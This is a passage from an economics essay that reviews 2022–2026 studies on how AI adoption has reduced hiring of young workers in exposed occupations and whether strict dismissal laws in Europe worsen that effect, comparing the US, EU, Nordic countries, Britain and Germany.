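The gap came from a fall in hiring. Young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often after 2022, and this rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations, but hiring fell further. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

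Changes in employment also varied with how people used AI. Anthropic publishes figures on which tasks people hand over to its chatbot, Claude, and which they work on with its help. Youth employment fell most in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over. It did not fall in the same way where they mainly used AI as a helper, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. This pattern fits the displacement effect better than it fits a general slump in office work.

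ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, so the pattern might not hold for the whole country. In a national household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for this age group was only 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. Most of the disagreement came from education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster than others in the survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was almost the same in the two sources, at 21 and 23 points. The finding is therefore much more reliable for the sectors where Levanon found output growing without jobs than for the economy as a whole.

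### AI agents and job adverts

For most of this period, using AI at work meant asking a chatbot questions. AI agents, which operate other software to carry out work in several steps, came into heavy use only from late 2025. At OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, agents accounted for 8.5 per cent of the text processed in September 2025 and 76.8 per cent a year later.

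Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, combined these records with 34.8 million job adverts from 1,784 US-listed companies. They could not see which companies used agents, so they inferred it from share prices. A company got a high score if, in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly, its shares did better than expected given the overall market's performance.

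For each standard deviation a company scored above the average, its job adverts grew by 2.1 per cent less over the next six months and 3.2 per cent less over nine. The six-month difference was larger, at 4.7 per cent, after Anthropic released a much more capable version of its programming agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. Before that release, high- and low-scoring companies had recruited at similar rates. The slowdown was confined to junior and mid-level jobs. There was no reliable change in adverts for senior staff or in advertised pay.

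Share prices measure the use of agents only indirectly. Borri and colleagues checked their scores against company reports and found that high-scoring companies were only about 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention agents later. The effect was largest in health companies, where agents are not an obvious substitute for most of the staff, so the scores may partly reflect something else. Job adverts are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because not every advert leads to a hire.

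Still, investors seem to have expected these companies to gain from agents, so their slower hiring is unlikely to be just a sign of failing businesses. It also fits the pattern of output growing without new junior jobs.

### How many jobs should output have brought in the euro area?

A fall in employment does not by itself mean that jobs are lagging output, because output may have fallen too. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026), in *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, dealt with this by estimating how employment in the euro area has normally moved with output since 2008. Their method is a version of Okun's law, a rule of thumb that links growth to the labour market:

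employment growth = constant + a × output growth this quarter + b × output growth last quarter + c × employment growth last quarter + residual.

The residual is the part of employment growth that output does not explain. Suppose the constant is zero, a is 0.4, b is 0.1 and c is 0.5. If output grew by 1 per cent both this quarter and last, and employment grew by 0.2 per cent last quarter, employment should grow by 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 per cent this quarter. If it grows by only 0.2 per cent, the residual is −0.4 percentage points, meaning that employment is growing more slowly than output growth would imply.

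Chaloupka and Dias da Silva did this for people aged 15 to 24 in each sector, using the sector's own output.

| Sector | Youth employment, early 2023 to early 2026 | Compared with what output would normally bring |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | −18.6% | Clearly weaker |
| Professional services | −5.3% | Now closer to normal, after a weak spell from 2024 |
| Financial services | −3.1% | Now closer to normal, after a weak spell from 2024 |
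| Industry | Falling | In line with weak output at first, but weaker recently |

Information and communication is the only sector with a large fall in young people's employment that output clearly fails to explain. It also contains most software firms, so AI is a plausible cause. But young people's employment has recently fallen short of what output would predict in industry too, where AI can take over a much smaller share of the work. This suggests that AI is not the only thing holding back young people's employment.

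The residual also measures how fast jobs grow, not whether there are too many or too few of them. If a sector hired 5 per cent more young people in 2022 and 2023 than its output justified, its later residuals would have to add up to −5 per cent for employment to return to normal. Young people's employment in the euro area grew unusually fast in those years, and Chaloupka and Dias da Silva think part of the later weakness could be a correction. They conclude that the evidence is not yet enough to blame either AI or remote work.

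It is also unclear whether European graduates are having the same trouble as American ones. Figures for people aged 15 to 24 are a poor guide to this, because many of them have no degree or are still studying. Among those aged 25 to 29, unemployment was 9.0 per cent in early 2026, almost the same as three years earlier, and employment growth had recently picked up. But in an October 2025 ECB survey of young graduates without a job, the share who thought their chances were worse than a year before was 23 percentage points higher than the share who thought them better. Their main complaint was a lack of suitable openings.

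The figures do not separate hiring from departures, which matters for the Eurosclerosis diagnosis. Young Europeans often have temporary contracts, so a software firm can let them go without paying dismissal costs. A fall of 18.6 per cent could come from such departures, a hiring freeze, or both.

### European firms that use AI

Studies of individual firms are more encouraging. According to Moder and Pommer's summary, Aldasoro and colleagues found that European firms that adopted AI became more productive without replacing workers in the short term.

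Jobs can lag output even when firms don't cut staff. If AI raises output per worker by 5 per cent and a firm keeps the same number of workers, it produces 5 per cent more without adding jobs. Any new jobs would have to come later, or at other firms where customers and owners spend the gains.

In 2025 the ECB asked firms more directly about hiring. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) analysed the replies of about 5,000 euro-area firms in *Artificial Intelligence: friend or foe for hiring in Europe today?* Two-thirds said their employees used AI, and a quarter had invested in it. Overall, firms that used AI were no more or less likely to be hiring than firms that did not. Firms that used it heavily were about 4 per cent more likely to be hiring, and firms that had invested in it were nearly 2 per cent more likely. Small firms accounted for these differences.

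Firms that used AI for research and new products hired more people. Only 15 per cent of the firms using AI did so to cut labour costs, and these hired less and laid off more people.

Such comparisons can mislead because growing firms adopt more AI. A firm that has just won a large order may buy AI and hire staff in the same month without either causing the other. The comparison of Dutch firms that automated had the same problem. Lebastard and Sondermann reduced it by comparing firms of similar size and age in the same country and sector, with similar changes in sales, profits, investment and outlook. They could not account for every difference between firms, such as better management, and their data do not show whether the AI or the hiring came first.

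Comparing firms with similar sales growth also leaves out some of the jobs AI creates. If AI brings in customers and a firm hires people to serve them, those jobs don't show up, because the firm is compared with others whose sales grew just as much. The comparison therefore tests roughly whether jobs lag output, meaning whether firms that use AI hire fewer people for a given rise in sales. In late 2025, European firms that used AI did not, on average.

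That may only mean it was too early to tell. Most of these firms had done little more than let their staff use AI tools, and the survey came before most of the growth in agent use. Lebastard and Sondermann mention a survey by the German ifo Institute, which found that many German companies expect AI to lead to some job cuts within five years. Surveys of firms that adopt AI also don't count jobs lost at their competitors.

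### The pandemic, interest rates and remote work

The effects of AI are hard to measure because any of three earlier changes could also have slowed the hiring of young office workers. Firms had hired heavily after the pandemic, the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and millions of office workers had started working from home.

The correction of post-pandemic hiring explains part of the American gap. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By late 2022, it had lost the 13 points gained during the pandemic. A return to normal would not produce the further 17-point fall since then.

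Levanon rejects the same explanation for his missing jobs because employment had only just reached its old trend in late 2022, so there was nothing to correct. His argument depends on his steep trend line. The November count implies about 32.6 million white-collar jobs in April 2023, on a path that has since reached 33.4 million. If that path rises by at least about 0.7 per cent a year, employment in 2023 was above it, and some of the later decline could well be a correction. However, a correction would not explain why employment then fell so far below the path.

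Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing exposed and unexposed occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Comparing occupations with a similar… | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 17.9 |
| sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
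| amount of remote work | 15.2 |
| share of graduates | 9.1 |
| level of all three | 8.0, not distinguishable from zero |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Higher rates hit building and manufacturing hardest, and AI can do little of that work. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on technology and finance in 2022.

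Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation for the decline in early-career hiring. Beginners learn a great deal from sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home may find beginners slower to train and less worth hiring. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which used online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work rather than AI accounted for the decline.

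British data support the same conclusion. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine AI models rate the exposure of British jobs. On all nine ratings, adverts for more exposed occupations fell relative to others after 2022. Once Henseke and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in jobs suited to remote work, the fall disappeared, and on seven of the nine ratings exposed occupations did better than others. The decline had also begun before ChatGPT was released.

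Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate as explanations because they apply to many of the same jobs. In the American data, only two of the occupations that people can do from home are among the 20% least exposed to AI. The best evidence therefore comes from exposed jobs that people mostly do on site, such as bank tellers, receptionists, filing clerks and bookkeeping clerks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in these exposed occupations too. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. Remote work probably explains some, but not all, of the American gap.

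Adjusting for education weakens the result most, halving the gap. After all three adjustments, the remaining estimate could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The records are not enough to tell which explanation is right. But the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, which a problem that affects only graduates would not easily explain.

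Another reason for caution is that some of the trend predates generative AI. Moder and Pommer found that American jobs at high risk from AI grew by about 15 percentage points less than low-risk jobs between 2019 and 2025. The gap began before ChatGPT's release and widened faster afterward.

AI has therefore probably caused part of the American gap, but the size of that part is not yet known. In the euro area, the evidence for an effect of AI comes mainly from young people in one sector.

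### A gap where protection is weakest

The American figures are evidence against any strong form of the Eurosclerosis diagnosis. Output in the white-collar sectors grew while employment fell, even though the United States has very light dismissal rules. Unemployment benefits don't explain the fall any better, since American benefits soon run out and first-time job seekers usually cannot claim them.

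The way the gap arose is as much a problem for the Eurosclerosis diagnosis as the gap itself. American firms hired fewer young people, and fewer young people left those firms. Economists expect strict dismissal law to produce this combination of low hiring and few departures, but it appeared in the United States without such a law.

Hiring costs alone can produce this pattern. Under Bentolila and Bertola's rule, if training costs 8 and dismissal is free, a firm neither hires nor dismisses while a worker's expected value above the wage is between 0 and 8. If AI lowers that value from 10 to 5 for a junior clerk, the firm stops recruiting clerks but keeps those it has already trained.

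A weaker form of the diagnosis is compatible with the same rule. If the firm also faces a dismissal cost and thinks AI may soon lower the clerk's value further, it will hire only if that value is well above 8. AI would then reduce hiring everywhere, but more where dismissal is expensive. The American gap is consistent with this claim but cannot test it, because dismissal was cheap for nearly all the firms in the data.

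## Whether hiring falls further where workers are better protected

To test whether dismissal law makes firms more reluctant to hire once AI arrives, researchers have to compare countries with different rules. The most direct comparison uses job adverts and supports the Eurosclerosis diagnosis, but studies of employment support it much less.

### Job adverts in 39 countries

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of job adverts from before and after the release of ChatGPT, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). In occupations such as data entry, where AI could automate many of the tasks, adverts fell by 6.1 per cent on average. The fall was larger in countries with stricter employment protection. Klein Teeselink and Carey think firms there hesitate to hire people who would be hard to dismiss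 if AI later took over their work.

A simple way to write the result is

change in adverts for exposed occupations = a + b × (country's strictness − average strictness).

Here a is the average change of −6.1 per cent, and b is the additional change for each point of strictness in dismissal law above the average. If b were −2, adverts would fall by 8.1 per cent in a country one point stricter than average and by 4.1 per cent in a country one point looser. If b were −0.2, the falls would be 6.3 and 5.9 per cent, and the law would hardly matter. The university's announcement gives the direction of this effect but not its size or margin of error, so it is better evidence that dismissal law has some effect than that it has a large one.

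The number of adverts makes the estimate of the average fall quite precise, but it helps much less with the comparison between countries with strict and loose rules, which rests on only 39 cases. Canton's study of AI adoption has the same weakness. Klein Teeselink and Carey also found smaller falls in countries with better digital infrastructure. If countries with loose rules tend to have better infrastructure, as Denmark does compared with Italy, infrastructure may explain some of the apparent effect of the law.

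Albanesi et al. (2024) studied earlier kinds of AI in 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019 and found that more exposed occupations had, on average, gained a larger share of employment. The result varied between countries, which seemed to be linked to employment protection, but also to education, competition between firms and how quickly technology spread. With 16 countries and at least four possible explanations, it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed.

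Even a large percentage fall in vacancies in exposed occupations may remove only a small share of all vacancies. Fewer than 10 per cent of American vacancies are in occupations with an AI exposure of 0.4 or more, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. If vacancies in a group of that size fell by 6.1 per cent, this would reduce the total by about 0.6 per cent.

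### Fewer adverts, the same number of jobs

Firms advertise jobs both to replace people who leave and to grow. Strict dismissal law reduces departures, so firms in countries with such laws need fewer replacements and post fewer adverts in a normal year. The same loss of jobs therefore causes a larger percentage fall in adverts there.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 clerks, and AI leaves firms in both needing 20 fewer. One country has loose job protection, and 200 clerks normally leave each year. The other has strict protection, and only 100 leave. Firms in both normally advertise to replace everyone who leaves. After AI, firms in the loose country dismiss ten clerks and don't replace ten who leave, while firms in the strict country dismiss nobody and don't replace 20 who leave.

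| | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adverts in a normal year | 200 | 100 |
| Clerks who leave by choice | 200 | 100 |
| Clerks dismissed after AI arrives | 10 | 0 |
| Adverts after AI arrives | 190 | 80 |
| Fall in adverts | 5% | 20% |
| Clerks at the end | 980 | 980 |

Job adverts fall by 20 per cent in the strict country and 5 per cent in the loose one, though both lose 20 jobs. If the loose country dismissed no one, its adverts would fall by 10 per cent, still half as much as in the strict country, because its turnover is higher. This difference in turnover is realistic, since Americans change jobs much more often than Europeans.

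The firms in this example know exactly how many clerks they need, so none of them is afraid to hire. Adverts still fall further in the strict country, which is the pattern Klein Teeselink and Carey found. Their explanation may be right, but a larger fall in adverts is not enough to establish it.

Two further comparisons would help show whether firms hire less because they fear being stuck with a worker or because they need fewer replacements. Firms that fear being stuck should cut hiring for permanent jobs much more than for temporary ones, whereas firms that need fewer replacements have no such reason to distinguish between them. If fear is the cause, employment in occupations exposed to AI should also be lower in a country with strict job protection than in a similar country with weak protection, at least among new recruits.

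Whatever the cause, a graduate without a job has 20 fewer openings to apply for in the strict country and ten fewer in the loose one, where established clerks lose the other ten jobs. Strict rules can therefore make it harder to get a first job without reducing the total number of jobs.

### Large firms on both sides of the Atlantic

Employment data avoid the problem with job adverts. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) used the same method for large firms in the United States and the EU, and found that junior employment had fallen by similar amounts in both.

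They used records from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online résumés, for January 2021 to October 2025. The full data cover 3,907 companies in the United States and 2,150 in the EU. Bagnoli and colleagues sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compared the groups within each firm:

log of expected staff in a group = firm's usual staffing of that group + anything affecting the whole firm that month + extra change in that group since October 2022.

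Suppose a firm had 100 junior staff in the least exposed occupations and 100 in the most exposed. Three years later it has 90 in the first group and 85.5 in the second. The method attributes the first group's 10 per cent fall to something that affected the whole firm, such as weak sales, and attributes only the second group's further 5 per cent fall, from 90 to 85.5, to whatever distinguishes exposed work.

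| Change from October 2022 to October 2025 | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All entry-level staff | −8.1% | −8.6% |
| All junior staff, one level higher | −6.4% | −7.2% |
| Entry-level staff, most exposed fifth relative to least | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior staff, second most exposed fifth relative to least | −5.0% | −5.1% |
| Junior staff, most exposed fifth relative to least | −4.0% | −5.3% |

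The last three rows do not show clearly larger falls in the EU, which would be expected if strict dismissal law made firms much more afraid of hiring for exposed work. Bagnoli and colleagues consider the differences too small to conclude that either region suffered more.

The comparison may understate the effect of the law in two ways. First, a company with enough staff on both sides of the Atlantic appears in both sets of data. If its head office in Chicago freezes junior hiring everywhere, employment falls in Milan too, whatever Italian law requires. Second, the method removes any change that affects all of a firm's staff equally, so a German firm that stops all hiring because it is unsure about AI would show no effect.

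Treating the EU as a single labour market is a further weakness, because it combines Denmark, where ending a job is cheap, with Italy, where it is very expensive. Hiring could have fallen further in countries with strict rules than in those with looser ones, and the EU average would not show the difference.

### What online résumés can miss

People write and update their own online profiles, which makes these records less reliable than payroll records. Someone who loses a job may leave it on their profile for months, and a graduate who never finds a first job may have no profile at all. Such errors matter most if people in different countries use their profiles differently. The American records cover 28.2 million people and the European ones only 12.8 million, although the EU has more workers, so Europeans with profiles may be less typical of their workforce.

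The records also exclude small companies, which employ a large share of workers in countries such as Italy. This partly helps a test of dismissal law, because large firms usually face the full rules while small ones are often exempt from some of them. But it also leaves out the firms where AI may have reduced hiring most, judging by evidence from Denmark.

A more serious concern is how Bagnoli and colleagues measured exposure. They combined the time workers spend on each task with the tone of news coverage about AI and that task. In a trial on the 30 Dow Jones companies, the standard measure gave a fall of 5.4 per cent for juniors in the least exposed fifth and 9.2 per cent in the most exposed. Their measure gave falls of 1.9 and 12.4 per cent, nearly tripling the gap. They chose it partly because it ranked the five groups in the expected order.

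Choosing a measure because it gives the expected result can exaggerate the link between AI and lost jobs. It distorts the comparison between the two regions less, because the same measure is applied to both. The similar results in the two regions are therefore more convincing than any claim about how much of the fall in hiring AI caused.

### Senior staff in Europe

A second analysis in the same paper points to a possible difference between the EU and the United States. Bagnoli and colleagues took 800 randomly chosen firms and correlated each occupation's exposure with the change in its share of the firm's staff. A correlation of −1 would mean that more exposed occupations always lost more, and zero would mean no link. With larger occupations given more weight, the correlations for the two lowest levels of staff were −0.22 and −0.18 in the EU, compared with −0.09 and −0.08 in the United States.

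A correlation measures how consistently two things move together, so a small, consistent fall can have a stronger correlation than a large, uneven one. The European losses were therefore not necessarily twice as large. This analysis also controls less thoroughly for other changes within firms. It is weak evidence that strict law reduced junior employment further.

The results for senior staff fit the theory of dismissal costs better. The most senior jobs in exposed occupations tended to grow as a share of employment in the EU, while exposed senior jobs in the 300 largest American firms tended to shrink as a share. Senior jobs should gain share in Europe if dismissal law protects established workers and firms adjust by hiring fewer beginners.

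Other possible explanations are that European firms promoted more people or had more work for experienced staff. The number of workers one step above junior level grew by 17.2 per cent in the EU and 10.3 per cent in the United States, but Bagnoli and colleagues cannot separate hiring, departures and promotion. If a firm promotes ten juniors and doesn't replace them, it has ten fewer junior jobs even though nobody has left.

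### Denmark, where dismissal is cheap

The four large Nordic countries all have generous unemployment benefits, so comparing them holds that institution roughly constant. Their dismissal rules differ, and Denmark's are the lightest. If dismissal costs are the main reason firms hire fewer people when AI arrives, hiring should fall less in Denmark than in Sweden or Finland.

Danish firms have nevertheless cut back on hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combines an official survey of firms' technology with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. It estimates the path each firm's employment was following in 2021 and 2022, then compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that did not. Employment at the firms that adopted AI fell further below its earlier path, and the gap was 6 per cent after two years and 11 per cent by late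 2025.

| Employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023, by late 2025 | Compared with trend, relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|
| All adopters | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff | About −15% |
| Larger adopters | No clear change |
| Occupations highly exposed to AI | −25% |
| Other occupations | −7% |

The firms shrank relative to trend by hiring less, not by laying people off. This affected young graduates most. These firms could have dismissed staff more cheaply than almost any others in Europe, but like American firms, they still preferred not to replace people who left.

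About half of the adopters also said that AI had not yet been profitable. Some may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve. This would resemble the caution that Klein Teeselink and Carey describe, but in a country where a bad hire is cheap to reverse. Even when dismissing a worker costs little, training costs alone can make it worthwhile to wait before hiring.

The Danish estimates depend heavily on firms' earlier growth trend. A firm that grew by 5 per cent a year in 2021 and 2022, then by 2 per cent a year, would be about 8 per cent below its old path after three years of slower growth, without cutting any jobs. The same calculation applies to firms that did not adopt AI, so this affects the comparison only if the adopters' earlier growth was more temporary than that of their competitors. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, because a firm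 may decide to adopt AI and to stop expanding as part of the same plan.

### Why another Danish study found no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* is more reassuring. It links survey answers from workers in 11 highly exposed Danish occupations to official monthly records. AI use had changed what people did at work, and many had taken on new AI-related tasks. But adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent.

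The two Danish results are compatible if AI mainly affects people whom firms do not hire. A clerk who keeps the same job and hours is counted as unaffected, and a graduate whom the department would otherwise have hired is not counted among its staff. Bonin and colleagues found no overall fall in large firms, only a shift from exposed to less exposed occupations, so workers in those firms would also show little change.

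National employment has hardly moved, because the firms that cut back employ too few people. If they have 3 per cent of a country's workers and their employment ends up 15 per cent below trend, total employment falls by less than half a per cent, even if nobody else hires the missing workers. Bonin and colleagues calculate that AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the weaker employment in Denmark's more exposed industries, and that the rest comes from those industries having more firms that were shrinking anyway.

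AI's effects on hiring have had more time to appear in Denmark than in most countries. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in Denmark is double the EU average and the highest in the Union. Hiring could still fall similarly in countries that adopted AI later, whether or not they have strict dismissal laws.

### Sweden, Norway and Finland

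Sweden is a better test of employment protection law than Denmark because its rules are stricter and its firms also use a lot of AI. Swedish records of the whole workforce show that by early 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 5.5 per cent in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones at the same employers. Employment of workers over 50 rose by 1.3 per cent. Higher interest rates account for part of Sweden's slowdown.

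This pattern again fits the theory about who bears the losses, but the size of the fall does not suggest that strict law deepened it. In the American payroll records, a comparison that also controlled for changes affecting whole firms found a 13 per cent fall for the same age group by July 2025. The Swedish and American figures use different definitions of exposed work, and the American one is a few months later, so the true difference could be much smaller. Even so, the errors would have to be large for the comparison to show that Swedish law had made things worse.

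In Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl found that employment grew by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. The difference is in the expected direction, but it gives little reason to think that Norwegian employers reacted more strongly than Danish ones.

Finland's rules are also stricter than Denmark's. Bagnoli and colleagues report that Kauhanen and colleagues, using records of the whole population, found no clear difference in employment or pay between more and less exposed occupations. The Finnish data cover only about the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The Danish gap almost doubled after its second year, so the Finnish result does not rule out a later fall.

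Among the Nordic countries, the one with the lightest dismissal rules did not have the strongest hiring. The Danish figures compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, while the Swedish figures compare occupations within firms, so the 11 per cent and 5.5 per cent are not directly comparable. But Danish firms clearly reduced recruitment in work exposed to AI. They should have had less reason to do so if fear of dismissal costs were the main cause.

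### Britain and Germany

Britain, like other common-law countries, has fairly loose dismissal rules, but its firms that are more exposed to AI have also hired less. In an interview, Klein Teeselink described a comparison of British firms and occupations before and after ChatGPT's release (Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*). The more exposed firms and occupations hired fewer people, employed fewer juniors and paid less than the others. The differences appeared mainly in well-paid industries and occupations.

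Klein Teeselink thinks uncertainty may explain all of this, because firms that do not know whether they will need people in a few years can wait to hire them. If so, uncertainty can reduce hiring even where dismissal is relatively cheap, though strict law might reduce it further.

The British evidence has the same problem with remote work as the American evidence. Henseke and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.82 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations has also been narrowing since 2017, so some of the apparent effect of AI may have started before ChatGPT's release, although Klein Teeselink reports that exposed and unexposed firms followed similar paths until then.

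If dismissal law matters a great deal, hiring should fall further in Germany, where the rules are much stricter. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), a working paper from the ifo Institute in Munich, reports that employment of young people starting their careers is falling in German occupations highly exposed to AI, while total employment is stable. But *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran 2026), published by the German employment agency's research institute, describes the effect on younger workers as growing but still small compared with that of the business cycle.

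German employers rarely give AI as a reason for not hiring people at the start of their careers. In a survey reported in ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), 29 per cent of personnel managers said they were not currently hiring any. Only 4 per cent of those managers cited AI and automation, or just over 1 per cent of everyone surveyed. Managers may not know why their budgets for new staff have shrunk. Still, a hiring freeze in Germany is poor evidence that AI and dismissal law are jointly reducing hiring, because so many firms have stopped hiring beginners for other reasons.

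### Do the countries line up?

The table lists the countries roughly from the loosest rules to the strictest. The descriptions of the law are Georgieff's, and the costs are Coatanlem and Coste's estimates for large companies that cut jobs.

| Country | Dismissal rules | Cost per job ended, in years of pay | Unemployment benefits | Employment or hiring in exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No statutory notice or severance at four years' tenure | 0.6 | About half of pay, for at most 26 weeks in most states | Down 13% for ages 22–25, relative to less exposed work, by July 2025 |
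| Denmark | Light rules on individual dismissal | 0.3 | Up to 90% of pay for up to two years, with a cap | 25% below trend at adopters by late 2025; no effect on exposed workers' earnings or hours |
| United Kingdom | Looser half of the OECD index | 1.5 | Low | Less hiring and fewer juniors |
| Norway | Consultation, unless the worker refuses it | No figure | Generous | Growth of 0.1%, against 0.3% in the least exposed work |
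| Sweden | Consultation or authorisation for even one economic dismissal | 0.8 | Generous | Down 5.5% for ages 22–25, relative to less exposed work, by early 2025 |
| Finland | Consultation or authorisation for even one economic dismissal | No figure | Generous | No clear effect in the first two years |
| Germany | Worker may stay until the final ruling if the works council objects | 2.6 | Fairly generous | Falling for beginners, but a small effect so far |

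The largest falls in hiring are near the top of the table, where workers have little protection against dismissal. A strong form of the Eurosclerosis diagnosis predicts the opposite. This does not show that strict rules protect hiring, because the studies cover different age groups, firms and dates, and American firms began using AI early. The comparison is too rough to rule out a modest effect of dismissal law, but a large effect should have been easier to see.

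Late adoption cannot explain the whole pattern, because Swedish and Finnish firms are among the EU's heaviest users of AI. It is a more plausible explanation for Germany.

Temporary contracts may be part of the explanation, because many young Europeans start on one. European firms can thus often avoid job-protection law most easily in the jobs where American hiring has fallen most. Strict rules would then do more to stop beginners from moving into permanent jobs than to stop them from being hired at all. Few of these studies separate temporary from permanent contracts.

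The job advert and employment results can both be right. Lower turnover in countries with strict employment protection would produce both the 39-country result and the similar falls in large American and European firms, even if employers in those countries were no more afraid to hire. The evidence does not prove this explanation, but it needs fewer assumptions than a large deterrent effect that shows up in job adverts but not in employment.

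### Comparing offices of the same company

Companies with offices in several countries could provide a better test. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied AI adoption in 41 countries using 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records. They treated a company as an adopter if its adverts mentioned using generative AI in the job, then looked at its foreign affiliates. A boom in an affiliate's local market is less likely to be the reason it adopted AI.

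After adoption, junior staff made up a smaller share of these affiliates' workforce than at similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because senior employment grew. Total employment may have risen slightly. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that over five years, senior jobs at adopting companies rose 6.7 per cent and junior jobs fell 3 per cent.

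If such a company began with 500 people at each level, it would end with about 534 senior and 485 junior staff. The junior share would fall from 50 to 47.6 per cent, even though the company would have 19 more employees. A falling junior share can mean that firms are creating jobs for experienced people, so researchers should not treat it as an equal loss of jobs.

The same approach could isolate the effect of dismissal law by comparing junior hiring in one company's Danish and Italian offices after it adopts AI, since both would have the same owners and much the same technology. If hiring fell further in Italy, and further for permanent jobs than for temporary ones, fear of dismissal costs would be a much stronger explanation than it is now. The comparison would still need to allow for differences in local demand and in how fully each office used AI.

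### What the figures can say about benefits

The four Nordic countries all have generous benefits, so benefits do not explain the differences among them. More widely, large falls in employment in AI-exposed jobs are not associated with generous benefits. The United States had a large fall even though its benefits last only a short time, while Finland has generous benefits and showed no clear effect in the early data.

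That is a weak test, because benefits should mainly affect how long people search for work after losing a job. Employment in an occupation can fall by 5 per cent whether the people who would have worked there find other work in a month or stay unemployed for two years. None of these studies follows people who lost exposed jobs and compares those with high and low benefits.

The drop in openings looks more like a fall in firms' demand for labour than a shortage of willing applicants. If generous benefits were making people turn down jobs in exposed occupations, firms would probably have to offer higher pay to fill them. But Danish wages did not respond to AI adoption, and British pay fell in more exposed firms.

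Unemployment benefits may have had little effect so far, because the adjustment in Denmark came through fewer hires, not layoffs, and first-time job seekers often cannot claim benefits. Ljungqvist and Sargent's theory can be properly tested only if AI starts to displace experienced workers in large numbers.

Researchers could compare people who lost similar jobs but were entitled to different unemployment benefits. Two programmers with the same experience might receive different shares of their old pay because one earned far more than the benefit cap. If programmers who received a smaller share consistently found work sooner, in jobs that were no worse, benefits would be slowing the move to new jobs. Belgium would be useful to study because it combined high AI use with benefits that long had no time limit.
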